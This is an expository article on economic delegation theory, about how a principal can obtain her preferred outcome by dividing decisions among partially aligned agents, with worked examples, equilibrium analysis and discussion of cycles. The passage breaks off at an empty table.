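# Delegating parts of a decision to partially aligned agents without incentive contracts or overruling

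## What does it mean to control an outcome by delegation alone?

Delegation is the transfer of a decision from one party, whom economists call the principal, to another, the agent. Most of what economists have written about delegation concerns the problem that the agent may want something different from what the principal wants. The principal usually deals with this by paying the agent for the right results or by keeping the power to overrule him. A smaller body of work is about how much control a principal has without either tool, when she can only choose who decides what, in what order, and who talks to whom.

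For example, a firm might have to choose the supplier, design and launch date of a new product. The owner wants the local supplier, the new design and an autumn launch. None of her three managers wants that combination. The head of production wants the local supplier and an autumn launch, but would keep the old design because a new one means retooling. The chief engineer wants the new design, an overseas supplier and a launch the following spring. The head of sales wants the new design and an autumn launch, but prefers the overseas supplier, who is cheaper.

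The owner loses something whichever manager she puts in charge of the whole product. Suppose instead that she lets the head of production choose the supplier, the engineer choose the design and the head of sales choose the launch date. Each chooses what he prefers, and the result is the local supplier, the new design and an autumn launch. None of the managers wanted that combination, but the owner did, and she got it without paying a bonus or reversing any decision.

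If the owner swaps the first two assignments, and the head of production and the engineer hold their views whatever the others decide, the engineer picks the overseas supplier and the head of production keeps the old design. The head of sales wants an autumn launch only for a new design and would rather clear an old one over the summer, so he moves the launch to summer. The owner gets nothing she asked for, even though the people and their wishes are the same as before.

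### The terms

The principal ("she") has a preferred outcome and assigns the decisions. An agent ("he") makes the decisions she assigns to him, according to his own preferences. Agents may be people, departments or AI systems.

A policy is one component of the overall decision, with a finite list of possible values. A policy vector gives one value for every policy, so it describes a complete outcome. If the firm chooses among two suppliers, two designs and three dates, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 policy vectors. The number grows fast as policies are added, and ten policies with three values each give 59,049 vectors.

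A preference order ranks all the policy vectors from best to worst. The ranking only has to be complete, meaning that it covers every pair of vectors, and transitive, meaning that someone who puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. It is simplest to rule out ties as well. A person's preference on one policy may depend on the others, just as the date the head of sales prefers depends on the design.

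Partial alignment is agreement between an agent and the principal on some policies, or in some circumstances, but not on the whole outcome. The head of production always agrees with the owner about the supplier, while the head of sales agrees with her about the date only when the design is new. A partially aligned agent need not be close to the principal overall. The engineer's favourite outcome matches the owner's on only one policy, but he is still the right person to choose the design.

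An organizational structure divides the policies into separate sets and assigns each set to one agent. The first best is the outcome the principal would choose if she knew everything the agents know and decided everything herself. Delegation works fully when it yields the first best, and otherwise one can ask how far short it falls.

### Paying agents and overruling them

An incentive contract rewards or penalizes an agent depending on what the agent does or achieves. For example, if keeping the old design is worth 5,000 to the head of production, a bonus of 6,000 will get him to choose the new one. The owner has to be able to observe which design he chose, and for the manager to trust the promise, a court or another third party has to be able to verify the choice too.

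A principal can easily see a design, but not effort, care or judgement, so she has to base pay for those on an imperfect measure of performance. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), on the work that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström the economics prize, explains that the harder it is to observe an agent's effort, the less his pay should depend on performance. It adds that measuring one part of a job well can make things worse if the other parts are hard to measure. Teachers whose salaries depend on test scores, for example, may neglect creativity and independent thinking, and a fixed salary can then give a better balance. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) reports that Holmström, after 25 years of work on such problems, concluded that inside firms it is "best to avoid high-powered incentives". This is a theorist's judgement about firms in general and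 doesn't show that bonuses fail in any given case, but it does make a principal without incentive contracts less unusual than she may seem.

A principal overrules an agent by reversing a decision the agent has already made. This requires no performance measure or bonus, but the principal must know enough to tell a bad decision from a good one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, build their theory on this point. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate possible projects, some of them very bad. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite and ignores the agent's advice. If she learns nothing, she does best to approve whatever the agent proposes, because she could pick a very bad project by choosing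 blindly.

Write p for the probability that she is informed and q for the probability that he is. Let B be her profit from her own favourite project, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of B that she expects from his. Before the cost of investigating, her expected profit is

pB + (1 − p)qαB.

For example, let B be 100, α 0.6 and q 0.8. A principal who is informed half the time expects 50 + 24 = 74, and the agent in effect decides in 40% of cases. If she is so busy with other matters that she is informed only a tenth of the time, she expects 10 + 43.2 = 53.2, and he in effect decides in 72% of cases, even though her right to overrule him hasn't changed. Aghion and Tirole add that urgency has a similar effect, because it leaves a superior little time to investigate.

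The right to overrule also weakens the agent's incentive to do research. In the same model, the agent gains from his own research only when the principal is uninformed, so his reward for extra effort is proportional to 1 − p, the probability that she is uninformed. The more often she steps in, the less effort he makes. This gives her a reason to give up the right to overrule, which she can do in the model by irrevocably granting the agent the right to make a particular decision. The model also excludes incentive pay by assuming either that the agent cannot bear any income risk or that no contract can refer to the principal's benefit, so he receives a constant wage.

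Whether a boss can surrender that right is disputed. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assert that she cannot, because she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and she can delegate only informally, through an understanding that both sides keep because each would lose more than they gained by breaking it. If they are right, the owner in the example has at best promised not to interfere, and she can be relied on to keep that promise only while she has reason to.

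Their point is strong for ordinary employment but weaker elsewhere. Shareholders cannot simply reverse most decisions of a board of directors, because corporate charters and the law reserve those decisions to the board. Some decisions also cannot be undone by anyone, such as the launch date of a product that is already on sale. So the condition "no overruling" is literally true for some principals, while for others it is an approximation that holds as long as they are too busy or too poorly informed to intervene, or have good reason to keep their word.

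### What the principal has left

Without incentive contracts or overruling, the principal can still divide the decision into parts and assign each part to an agent. She can also set the agenda, which is the order in which the agents decide. If the head of sales had to commit to a launch date while the old design was still in force, he would choose summer, and the owner would lose her autumn launch even though she had assigned every part of the decision to the right agent. Finally, she can arrange who talks to whom, for instance by making sure the head of sales hears about the new design before he books the advertising.

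A principal who knows what she wants would often just decide everything herself. The theory assumes that she makes no decisions directly, partly because real principals lack the time or the legal right to make them, and partly because this assumption isolates what she can achieve only by choosing who decides what.

Economists had already treated decision rights as a substitute for pay, but for a different purpose. In Hart's work on incomplete contracts, which cannot specify what to do in every eventuality, the holder of a decision right gets a better bargain later and so has more reason to invest now. The Nobel Prize account therefore describes allocating decision rights as an alternative to paying for performance. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* is closer to the owner's situation because it assumes that contracts can assign only decision rights. But it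 seeks efficiency for the whole organization, and it gives control to the party with the most at stake. The owner in the example wants her own favourite outcome. She gives the design to the engineer because he will choose what she would have chosen, and it doesn't matter how much he cares about it.

This way of thinking goes back to the organization theorist James March. His 1962 paper, "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition", started from the postulates that each member of an organization has a consistent ranking of the possible outcomes and that the members cannot all have their first choice at once. The executive is a "political broker", in the phrase that Gibbons quotes, and cannot settle the conflict just by paying the participants and getting them to agree on a higher goal. The formal model of delegation without incentives begins with March's postulates and assumes that the conflict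 is permanent. The principal does not try to change what anyone wants. The question is whether she can arrange the decisions so that people who still disagree with her and with each other produce the outcome she wants.

The source of the managers' disagreement doesn't matter in the model either. They may be looking after their own departments, or they may all want the firm to prosper but sincerely disagree about how. Either way, the principal works only with each manager's ranking.

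### Why one decision is not enough

Suppose the supplier and the design are already fixed and only the launch date is open. The owner wants to launch in autumn. If some manager also wants autumn, she can get it by letting him decide. If none does, delegation can't help her, because a single decision can't be divided and any manager would choose another date. So the case of a single decision is trivial when the principal knows everyone's preferences.

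Delegation also fails if she treats the whole product as one decision with twelve possible values, because no manager's favourite among the twelve is hers. She succeeded in the example only because she split the product into separate decisions, which let her use each manager only where he agreed with her. Such a division does not always exist, and it takes a theorem to establish when it does.

Dividing a decision adds a difficulty because agents react to one another. The standard tool for analyzing this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, such that nobody can do better by changing only his own. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating. The good outcome in the owner's firm is a Nash equilibrium, since each manager is content with his own choice given what the other two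 have chosen, although all three would change something in a colleague's department if they could.

### Known preferences and private information

So far the owner has known exactly what each manager wants, and no manager has known anything about the product that she does not. Under those conditions her problem resembles a puzzle of matching agents to policies, and the strength of the agents' preferences does not matter. The engineer may detest the local supplier and the autumn launch, but this does her no harm as long as he picks the new design when that decision is his. The model also assumes that agents are not strategic. An agent called to decide takes the option he ranks highest at that moment, and does not accept a worse one to influence what his colleagues choose later.

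In the other version of the problem, an agent has private information, meaning he knows a fact relevant to the decision that the principal does not. Suppose only the engineer knows how long the new design needs for testing. The owner's favourite date and the first best now both depend on something she does not know. Also suppose that, for any given testing time, he would launch four weeks later than she would. This difference between what the agent and the principal would choose, given the same facts, is the agent's bias.

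She can ask him, but his answer is what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that it is costless, binds nobody and cannot be verified. He has a reason to overstate the testing time, so she has a reason to discount what he tells her. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such communication can still be useful, but that it doesn't generally lead to efficient results.

Or she can let him set the date. The date will then reflect the real testing time, but it will be four weeks later than she would like. Even a single decision is no longer trivial here, because delegation can benefit her without any manager sharing her favourite date, and because the size of the disagreement now matters. The engineer's knowledge may justify accepting a bias of four weeks, but probably not a bias of a year.

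## When does dividing a decision among agents give the principal what she wants?

With other managers, the owner in the example might have had no way of dividing up the product that gave her the outcome she wanted. In *Divide and conquer*, Settepanella, Amendola and colleagues (2022) give an exact condition for such a division to exist. They assume that the principal knows how every agent ranks the possible outcomes and that these rankings never change.

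### The model

There are n policies and h agents. The values of a policy need not be numbers, and Settepanella and colleagues give suppliers and research projects as examples. They exclude ties from the rankings for simplicity but say this restriction is almost always unnecessary.

In an organizational structure, an agent may hold several policies, one or none. Each of the n policies can go to any of the h agents, so there are hⁿ possible structures, or 3³ = 27 for the owner's firm. In real organizations, several units often decide on the same policy. Settepanella and colleagues leave such overlaps out of the model, although they suspect a principal could sometimes use them to her advantage.

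Some policy vector is always in force, beginning with the status quo. On his turn, an agent picks the vector he ranks highest among the one in force and those he could produce by changing only his own policies. There is always exactly one such vector, because his ranking covers every vector and has no ties. This is his best change, and it may be no change. An agent who controls no policies can only keep the vector in force.

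In the owner's firm, the head of sales controls only the launch date, and the change he likes best is to move the old design's launch to summer. He would prefer the new design with an autumn launch, but he cannot get that combination by changing the date.

A local equilibrium is a policy vector that no agent wants to change by altering only the policies he controls. The same vector may be a local equilibrium under one structure but not another.

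### The theorem

Settepanella and colleagues prove, as their main result (Theorem 3.1), that a policy vector x is a local equilibrium of at least one organizational structure if and only if the policies can be divided among the agents so that each agent ranks x above every other vector he could produce by changing only his own share.

In symbols, let dᵢ be the share of agent i. The shares must not overlap and must together cover all the policies, though some may be empty. The condition is that, for every agent i,

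x ≻ᵢ y for every vector y ≠ x that differs from x only in policies belonging to dᵢ,

where x ≻ᵢ y means that agent i ranks x above y.

To prove this, suppose first that such a division exists, the principal adopts it as her structure, and x is in force. Any agent she calls can change x only to vectors he ranks below it, so he leaves x alone. This holds whatever order she calls the agents in, so x is a local equilibrium. Conversely, suppose x is a local equilibrium of some structure. That structure divides the policies among the agents, and no agent wants to change x within his share. Each agent therefore ranks x above everything else he could produce, so the division meets the condition.

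The theorem nearly restates the definition, so its proof is short, but it is useful because it lets the principal examine the agents one at a time. Whether an agent would leave x alone depends only on his own ranking and on which policies he holds, since at x the other policies have the same values whoever chose them. For each agent, the principal can list the sets of policies she could safely give him. She then has to find one set from each list so that together they cover every policy exactly once.

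In the owner's firm, only the head of production would keep the local supplier. The engineer and the head of sales would each keep the new design, and the head of production and the head of sales would each keep the autumn launch. So structures other than the one she chose would also work. If the head of sales wants a new design and an autumn launch whichever supplier the firm uses, the owner can give him both decisions and leave the engineer with none.

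The theorem doesn't depend on the principal's own ranking. She applies its condition to her favourite vector and, if that vector fails, to her next choice, and so on down her list. If a vector meets the condition, the agents will not change it once it is in force, but they may not reach it from a different vector.

### An example with six outcomes

Settepanella and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two policies and three agents. Call the policies A and B. A can take the values 0, 1 and 2, and B can take the values 0 and 1, so there are six policy vectors. A's value comes first, so that 21 means A = 2 and B = 1. The agents have these rankings:

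| Agent | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 00 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| 2 | 21 | 11 | 01 | 00 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 20 | 21 |

An agent who holds only A can choose among 00, 10 and 20 when B is 0, and among 01, 11 and 21 when B is 1. An agent who holds only B can choose between 00 and 01 when A is 0, between 10 and 11 when A is 1, and between 20 and 21 when A is 2. An agent who holds both can choose any of the six combinations.

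Take agent 1. If he holds only A, he picks 00 when B is 0 and 01 when B is 1, so these are the two vectors he would leave alone. If he holds only B, he prefers 01 to 00, 10 to 11 and 20 to 21, so he would leave 01, 10 and 20 alone. If he holds both, he would leave only his favourite, 01, alone. The same comparisons for the other agents give the full list of vectors that each would leave alone:

| Agent | Holding only A | Holding only B | Holding both |
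|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00, 01 | 01, 10, 20 | 01 |
| 2 | 00, 21 | 01, 11, 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 00, 11 | 00, 11, 20 | 00 |

When different agents hold A and B, a local equilibrium is a vector that both of them would leave alone. For example, if agent 3 holds A, he would keep 00 and 11. If agent 2 holds B, he would keep 01, 11 and 21. The only vector on both lists is 11. There are 3² = 9 possible structures, and going through all of them gives these local equilibria:

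| | B to agent 1 | B to agent 2 | B to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to agent 1 | 01 | 01 | 00 |
| A to agent 2 | none | 21 | 00 |
| A to agent 3 | none | 11 | 00 |

The principal can therefore make four of the six vectors a local equilibrium: 00, 01, 11 and 21. (Settepanella and colleagues list only two structures for 00, but giving A to agent 1 and B to agent 3 also makes it a local equilibrium under their definition.) In the two structures without a local equilibrium, the agents never stop changing each other's results.

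Agents 2 and 3 rank the vector 11 second, and agent 1 ranks it last. A principal who wants 11 can still get it by giving A to agent 3 and B to agent 2. Agent 2 would like to change A to 2, but he controls only B, and changing B would give 10, which he likes less. Agent 3 would prefer 00, but he controls only A, and changing A would give 01 or 21, both of which he ranks below 11. Agent 1 controls neither policy, so he cannot change the outcome.

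If the principal swaps the two assignments, 11 does not last, because agent 2 now holds A and changes it to 2. The only local equilibrium is then 00, agent 3's favourite.

No structure gives her 10 or 20. Every agent prefers 00 to both, and 00 differs from each only in A. Whichever agent holds A will therefore move away from 10 or 20, whatever else he holds. A principal who wants 10 would need a new agent who prefers A = 1 when B is 0.

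### Why preferences on one policy may depend on another

An agent's preferences are separable if the value he prefers for each policy doesn't depend on the values of the other policies. Agent 2 has a separable preference on B, since he always wants it to be 1. Agent 3's preference on A is not separable, since he wants A to be 0 when B is 0 and 1 when B is 1.

The theorem does not require separable preferences, because it compares x only with vectors that differ from it within a single agent's share. To know whether agent 3 would keep 11 when he holds A, the principal needs to know what he wants when B is 1, but not what he would choose if B were 0.

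If every agent had separable preferences, the principal could obtain only values that appear in some agent's favourite vector. An agent with separable preferences always wants the same value of A, so his favourite vector contains that value, and if he holds A, he leaves x alone only if x contains it too. In the example, the three favourites are 01, 21 and 00, and none of them has A = 1. The principal still gets A = 1, because agent 2 sets B to 1 and agent 3 then prefers A = 1. The owner of the firm also relied on one agent's decision to bring another into agreement with her when she gave the launch date to the head of sales.

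This dependence also has a drawback. When one agent changes a policy, another may no longer be happy with his earlier choice, and his revision may upset a third. Settepanella and colleagues treat these knock-on effects both as a source of conflict and as something the principal may be able to exploit.

The principal's own preferences may not be separable either. For example, if A = 1 provides a machine and B = 1 provides the power supply it needs, she may rank 11 first and 10, the machine without power, last. An outcome that matches her favourite on most policies may therefore be worth very little to her, so counting matches is a poor way to judge a delegation structure that doesn't produce her favourite.

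### The game the principal creates

Computer scientists had already studied a closely related problem in game-theoretic terms. When the principal assigns the policies, she creates a game among the agents. Each agent's strategy is a choice of values for all the policies he holds. Together, the strategies make up a policy vector, which each agent judges by his own ranking.

An agent's strategy in this game is his choice of his own policies. The local equilibria of a structure are therefore exactly the game's Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that no agent picks at random. An agent without policies has only one strategy, doing nothing, so he satisfies the equilibrium condition automatically. The principal chooses which game the agents play by choosing a structure, and she can use Theorem 3.1 to determine whether any available game has her favourite vector as an equilibrium.

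The two approaches describe the agents differently. Game theorists often justify an equilibrium by assuming that the players know a good deal about one another. *Delegating Decisions in Strategic Settings* (Dunne, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2020), for example, assumes that everybody's goals are common knowledge. In the model of Settepanella and colleagues, the agents only have to see which vector is in force when their turn comes. But the equilibria are the same vectors in both, so a result about one approach can be useful for the other.

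Dunne and colleagues work with Boolean games, in which every policy is a yes-or-no decision and each agent has a goal that is either met or not. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) describes each agent in such a game as a dictator over the decisions he controls.

Their main example is a prime minister with three posts to fill. The finance minister will decide whether to raise taxes, the energy minister whether to phase out coal, and the trade minister whether to make an agreement with trade bloc A or bloc B. The candidates are an environmentalist, a free-trade libertarian and a populist. Each approves of some of the eight possible outcomes and disapproves of the rest. The prime minister wants a stable outcome that at least two of the candidates approve of.

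Assigning the same three candidates to different ministries can change the outcome, even if their goals stay the same. If the libertarian gets finance, the populist gets energy and the environmentalist gets trade, the only equilibrium is to leave taxes alone, phase out coal and sign with bloc A, and a majority approves. If the populist gets finance, the environmentalist gets energy and the libertarian gets trade, the only equilibrium is to raise taxes, phase out coal and sign with bloc A, and a majority approves of that too. If the libertarian gets finance, the environmentalist gets energy and the populist gets trade, there is no equilibrium.

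A fourth cabinet, with the environmentalist at trade, the libertarian at energy and the populist at finance, has two equilibria. A majority of the ministers approves of the first, but only one minister approves of the second. Dunne and colleagues call it weak delegation when at least one equilibrium meets the principal's goal, and strong delegation when there is an equilibrium and every equilibrium meets it. This cabinet achieves only weak delegation. Theorem 3.1 also guarantees only weak delegation, since it establishes that the principal's vector is an equilibrium of some structure but doesn't rule out other equilibria of that structure.

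A cautious principal can judge each structure by its worst equilibrium, as Dunne and colleagues propose for principals who assign a number to every outcome and want the highest number possible. If the prime minister scored each outcome by how many of the three measures (the tax rise, the coal phase-out and the agreement with bloc A) it included, the first cabinet would be worth 2 and the second 3. This method assigns no value to a cabinet without an equilibrium, so she would leave it out of the comparison.

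Boolean games also show why it helps to exclude ties. In an earlier paper of the same title, Kraus and Wooldridge (2012) describe two agents and two yes-or-no decisions. One agent wants the answers to match, and the other wants them to differ. If each agent controls one decision, there is no equilibrium, because whichever agent is dissatisfied can get his way by changing his own answer. If the agent who wants a match controls both, "yes" to both and "no" to both are equally good for him and both are equilibria, so a principal who wants two yeses cannot count on getting them. Under the strict rankings of Settepanella and colleagues, an agent who controls every policy has a single favourite and will always choose it.

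### What changes when an agent holds fewer policies

Settepanella and colleagues don't state the next two results in general form, but both follow from their definitions in a few steps.

An agent who would leave x alone when he holds several policies would also leave it alone if he held only some of them. With fewer policies, he can produce only alternatives to x that he could already produce, and he ranked x above all of those. In the example, agent 1 would leave 01 alone when he holds both policies, so he would also leave it alone when he holds only A or only B.

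Dunne and colleagues prove a closely related proposition for Boolean games in which some decisions already belong to particular agents and others are still unassigned. An agent who receives an extra decision gains new ways to change the outcome and loses none. Assigning the remaining decisions can therefore destroy an equilibrium but never create one.

The reverse does not hold. Agent 3 would leave 11 alone if he held only A or only B, but if he held both, he would change both and move to 00. So if the principal plans to give an agent several policies at once, it is not enough to check that he agrees with her on each one separately.

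This gives the principal a reason to prefer small shares, but any policy she takes from one agent must go to another, who may be less suitable. For example, 01 is a local equilibrium if agent 1 holds both policies, but not if the principal moves B to agent 3, because agent 3 prefers 00 to 01.

### What changes when the principal can copy agents

The difficulty of finding another suitable holder would disappear if the principal could copy her agents. Suppose she can make any number of copies of each agent, and each copy has the same ranking as the original and acts separately. The condition in the theorem then becomes much simpler. Her favourite vector x is a local equilibrium of some structure if and only if, for each policy, some agent prefers x to every vector that differs from x only in that policy.

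If this condition holds, the principal can give each policy to a separate copy of an agent who agrees with her on it. No copy wants to change its one policy, so x is a local equilibrium. Conversely, suppose x is a local equilibrium of some structure. For any policy, the agent who holds it doesn't want to change x when he controls his whole share. By the result about smaller shares, he also wouldn't want to change x if he held only that policy. So he prefers x to every change of that policy alone, and the condition holds.

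The second half of this argument doesn't use copies, so the policy-by-policy condition is necessary even when the principal cannot copy anyone. Copying only makes the condition sufficient as well. Settepanella and colleagues note that the condition is necessary for policies with two values. They also point out that a principal who can find a different suitable agent for each policy already has a structure that works without copies.

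In the example with all three agents, copying an agent adds nothing, since 00, 01, 11 and 21 are still the only vectors that pass. Copying helps if agent 2 leaves and the principal wants 11. She can then rely only on agent 3, because agent 1 would change 11 whichever policy he controlled. Agent 3 is suitable for A or B alone, but not for both together. With a second copy of him, she can give A to one copy and B to the other, which makes 11 a local equilibrium again.

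Adding copies of the agents would never get her 10 or 20, because copies have the same ranking as the originals and every one of them would still change A to 0. If a vector fails on a single policy, the principal needs an agent with different preferences.

The condition is much weaker than requiring one agent to share the principal's favourite. A single manager in charge of the whole product would have to rank the owner's vector above the 11 others. If different people hold the three decisions, one has to prefer the local supplier to the overseas one, another has to prefer the new design to the old one, and the third has to prefer an autumn launch to two other dates. That makes four comparisons, each made with the other two decisions set as the owner wants. For ten policies with three values each, a single agent would have to rank the principal's vector above 59,048 others, while ten agents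 with one policy each would have to agree with her on only 20 comparisons in total.

All of this depends on the copies acting separately. Both copies of agent 3 prefer 00 to 11, but neither can produce 00 alone. Changing only A gives 01 or 21, changing only B gives 10, and they rank all three below 11. If they could agree to change A and B simultaneously, they would, and the principal would lose 11. She therefore needs to ensure that nobody can combine the two changes, and having two agents is only one way to do this. A single agent 3 would also leave 11 alone if he decided A and B on separate occasions, each time treating the other policy as settled and never planning ahead. In the model of Settepanella and colleagues, however, an agent changes all his policies together on his turn.

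00 is also a local equilibrium, because the copies don't coordinate and neither wants to change it on its own. Which of the two vectors they settle on depends on where they start and, from some starting points, on who moves first.

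## Will the agents reach that outcome and stay there?

Even under a suitable structure, the agents may never reach the principal's favourite vector. They start from whatever is in force when she delegates, and their changes may lead to a different equilibrium or cycle without settling. If they can plan ahead or make deals with each other, which the model rules out, they may abandon her favourite even after reaching it.

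### Taking turns

In the model of Settepanella and colleagues, the agents take turns in an order set by the principal's agenda, on which every agent appears at least once. The first agent makes his best change to the status quo, the next makes his best change to the result, and so on. When the agenda ends, it repeats.

The agents must either reach a local equilibrium, where nobody changes anything any more, or cycle through the same series of policy vectors forever. There are finitely many policy vectors and finitely many places on the agenda, so at some point the same vector must be in force at the same place for a second time. From then on everything repeats, because an agent's best change depends only on the vector in force.

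Both endings occur in the example with six outcomes. If agent 1 holds A and agent 2 holds B, they reach 01 from every starting point. From 21, for instance, agent 1 changes A to 0, and then neither of them wants to change anything else. Now suppose the principal swaps the two assignments, so that agent 1 holds B and agent 2 holds A. Starting from 21, they make these changes:

1. Agent 1 changes B to 0, because he prefers 20 to 21.
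2. Agent 2 changes A to 0, because he prefers 00 to 10 and 20.
3. Agent 1 changes B back to 1, because he prefers 01 to 00.
4. Agent 2 changes A back to 2, because 21 is his favourite.

The agents are now back at 21 and start again. Calling them in a different order doesn't help, because at each of these four vectors only one agent wants to change anything. If they start at 10 or 11, they join the same cycle.

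The cycle comes from combining the two agents' rankings, though each ranking is consistent on its own. Agent 2 wants A to be high when B is high and low when B is low, while agent 1 wants one of them high and the other low.

A cycle is usually bad for the principal because nothing is ever settled, and if the decisions have to take effect on a certain date, she gets whatever is in force that day. She may not mind if every vector in the cycle suits her. *An Implementation Approach to Rotation Programs* (2021) uses a standard that allows for such cycles. The designer in that paper also decides who may change what, but she aims for a set of outcomes. People can reach this set from any outcome outside it through a series of improving changes.

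### One equilibrium or several

A global equilibrium is a structure's only local equilibrium, and the agents reach it from every starting vector. When agent 1 holds A and agent 2 holds B, 01 is a global equilibrium.

Even if there is only one local equilibrium, the agents may never reach it, because they can get caught in a cycle. Suppose two agents each set one policy to 0, 1 or 2. Each agent picks 0 if the other's policy is 0. Otherwise, the first agent copies the second, and the second picks whichever of 1 and 2 the first did not pick. The only local equilibrium is 00, but from 11 the agents go to 12, 22, 21 and back to 11, so they never reach it.

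The two copies of agent 3, one holding A and the other B, have two local equilibria, 00 and 11. Depending on the status quo and the agenda, they end up at the following vectors:

| Status quo | Holder of A goes first | Holder of B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 |
| 10 | 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 00 | 00 |
| 21 | 11 | 00 |

Marengo and Settepanella (2014), in *Social choice among complex objects*, define an equilibrium's basin of attraction as the set of starting points from which a process can end in that equilibrium. The basin of 11 here consists of 01, 10, 11 and 21. A principal who wants 11 can get it from a status quo of 01, 10 or 21 by calling the right copy first, but no agenda will get her there from 00 or 20.

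### Choosing an equilibrium by announcement

The owner may still be able to get the equilibrium she wants by announcing it. For example, two departments both use an old file format, and the owner would like them to use a new one. Each department wants to use whatever format the other uses. If each responds only to the other's current choice, neither will switch, because neither wants to go first. But if the owner announces that both will switch on 1 March, and each expects the other to do so, each does best by switching too.

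The announcement is cheap talk. It comes with no reward and reverses no decision, and works only by changing what each department expects the other to do. This goes slightly beyond the model, in which agents don't form expectations. In the model's terms, the announced vector replaces the status quo, and each agent makes his best change to the announced vector.

An announcement can work only if the announced vector is a local equilibrium. If the principal in the six-outcome example announced 10, the agent holding A would change it to 0 even if he expected everyone else to comply. Announcing an equilibrium may still not be enough. The two copies of agent 3 both prefer 00 to 11, so each may doubt that the other will follow an announcement of 11. The departments have no such doubts, because neither cares which format they share.

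### What rules out cycles

Announcements don't help if the agents have no equilibrium to settle on, so the principal also needs to know when she can rule out cycles. The easiest case is separable preferences, where each agent wants the same values for his policies whatever the other policies are. He sets those values on his first turn and keeps them, so the process ends after one round. But with separable preferences the principal would lose outcomes such as 11 in the six-outcome example, which she can get only because agent 3's choice of A depends on B.

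The agents do settle, however, when dependence runs only one way. In the structure that gives her 11, agent 2 always sets B to 1, whatever agent 3 does, and agent 3 then adjusts A. More generally, if she can line up the agents so that each one's best choice depends only on the choices of those ahead of him, the first settles on his first turn, the second no later than his next turn after that, and so on. They reach the same vector from every starting point, so it is a global equilibrium.

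The managers in the owner's firm form such a line, because the launch date depends on the design but the design doesn't depend on the date. So if the owner calls the head of sales too early, she loses her autumn launch only when his first choice is final. If he gets another turn after the engineer has chosen the new design, he changes the date to autumn.

A broader condition, from the theory of potential games, is that every policy vector can be given a score that rises whenever an agent changes his own policies to his own advantage. The agents don't need to know or care about the score. Since every such change raises it, they can never return to a vector they have left, and since there are finitely many vectors, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Copies of a single agent always play a potential game because their common ranking can serve as the score, so the two copies of agent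 3 never cycle, although they may stop at the wrong equilibrium.

In potential games, the order of play hardly affects whether the agents reach an equilibrium. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) finds that it matters much more across games in general. Players who take turns in a fixed, repeating order reach an equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games, while players who move in a random order reach one in almost all large games that have one.

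The repeated agenda of Settepanella and colleagues is a fixed order of this kind, so a principal with many agents and no reason to expect a potential might do better to pick the next agent at random. But the finding is about randomly drawn games, and real departments' interests usually follow some pattern. A random order also doesn't always help. In the example with the values 0, 1 and 2, agents who start at 11 never reach 00, in whatever order they move. Even when the agents reach an equilibrium, it may not be the one she wants.

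### Institutions that stop majorities from going in circles

Political scientists already knew this problem from voting. When a group votes on several issues at once, often no proposal beats every other, so a majority can always be found for another change. In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to institutions that limit such changes. A legislature, for example, gives each committee a jurisdiction and has rules about who may amend what. An outcome can then be stable because nobody may propose the combination of changes that would defeat it. Shepsle called this a structure-induced equilibrium and thought the concept applied to many kinds of organization.

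De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010), in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, define a version of this equilibrium, which Gerald Kramer had developed independently. In it, each policy is what the majority would choose, given all the other policies. Replacing the majority on each policy with an individual agent makes this a local equilibrium of an organizational structure.

One objection is that people who dislike an outcome will also dislike the rules that produce it, so the conflict will return once they can vote on the rules. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) addresses this by studying which voting rules are self-maintaining, meaning that no coalition able to replace the rule prefers another. In the delegation model, only the principal can change the structure, so the objection applies only if the agents can trade their assignments without her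 knowledge.

Marengo and Settepanella study how the grouping of issues affects a group's choice. Their running example is a group of friends who have to decide where to go (restaurant or cinema), when (8 or 10 o'clock) and how (by car or on foot). In one version, a majority prefers the restaurant at 8 by car to the cinema at 8 on foot, the cinema at 8 on foot to the restaurant at 10 on foot, and the restaurant at 10 on foot to the restaurant at 8 by car. A fourth plan, the cinema at 10 by car, loses to each of these three. Any two of the four plans differ in exactly two respects. Which of them are stable depends on what the friends vote on together:

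| How the friends vote | Stable plans |
|---|---|
| Everything at once | None |
| Place and time together, transport separately | Restaurant at 8 by car; cinema at 8 on foot |
| Time and transport together, place separately | Restaurant at 10 on foot; cinema at 8 on foot |
| Place and transport together, time separately | Restaurant at 8 by car; restaurant at 10 on foot |
| Everything separately | All four |

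(Marengo and Settepanella count fewer stable plans, but these are the ones that follow from the majority preferences they list.)

Voting on smaller bundles makes cycles less likely but creates more stable outcomes, which gives more power to whoever controls the grouping, the status quo and the agenda. In *Decidability in complex social choices*, Amendola, Marengo and colleagues (2013) confirm with numerical and probabilistic results that dividing a decision this way is very likely to produce local optima even if no plan beats all others. Marengo and Settepanella regard the power to form the bundles as in some sense stronger than the power to set the agenda, because the agenda affects only which stable outcome the group reaches from a given starting point, not whether an outcome is stable. The agenda has the same limited effect in delegation.

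Their finding about cycles is harder to apply to delegation. In voting, a majority's preferences can themselves be circular, and dividing the issues hides this. An individual agent's preferences are never circular, so cycles in delegation arise only because the principal has divided the decision among different agents.

### Agents who look ahead

So far, no agent has accepted a worse option now to get a better outcome later. The following example, which does not come from the literature, shows how much depends on this. There are two yes-or-no policies, A and B, and two agents with these rankings:

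| Agent | Best | 2nd | 3rd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
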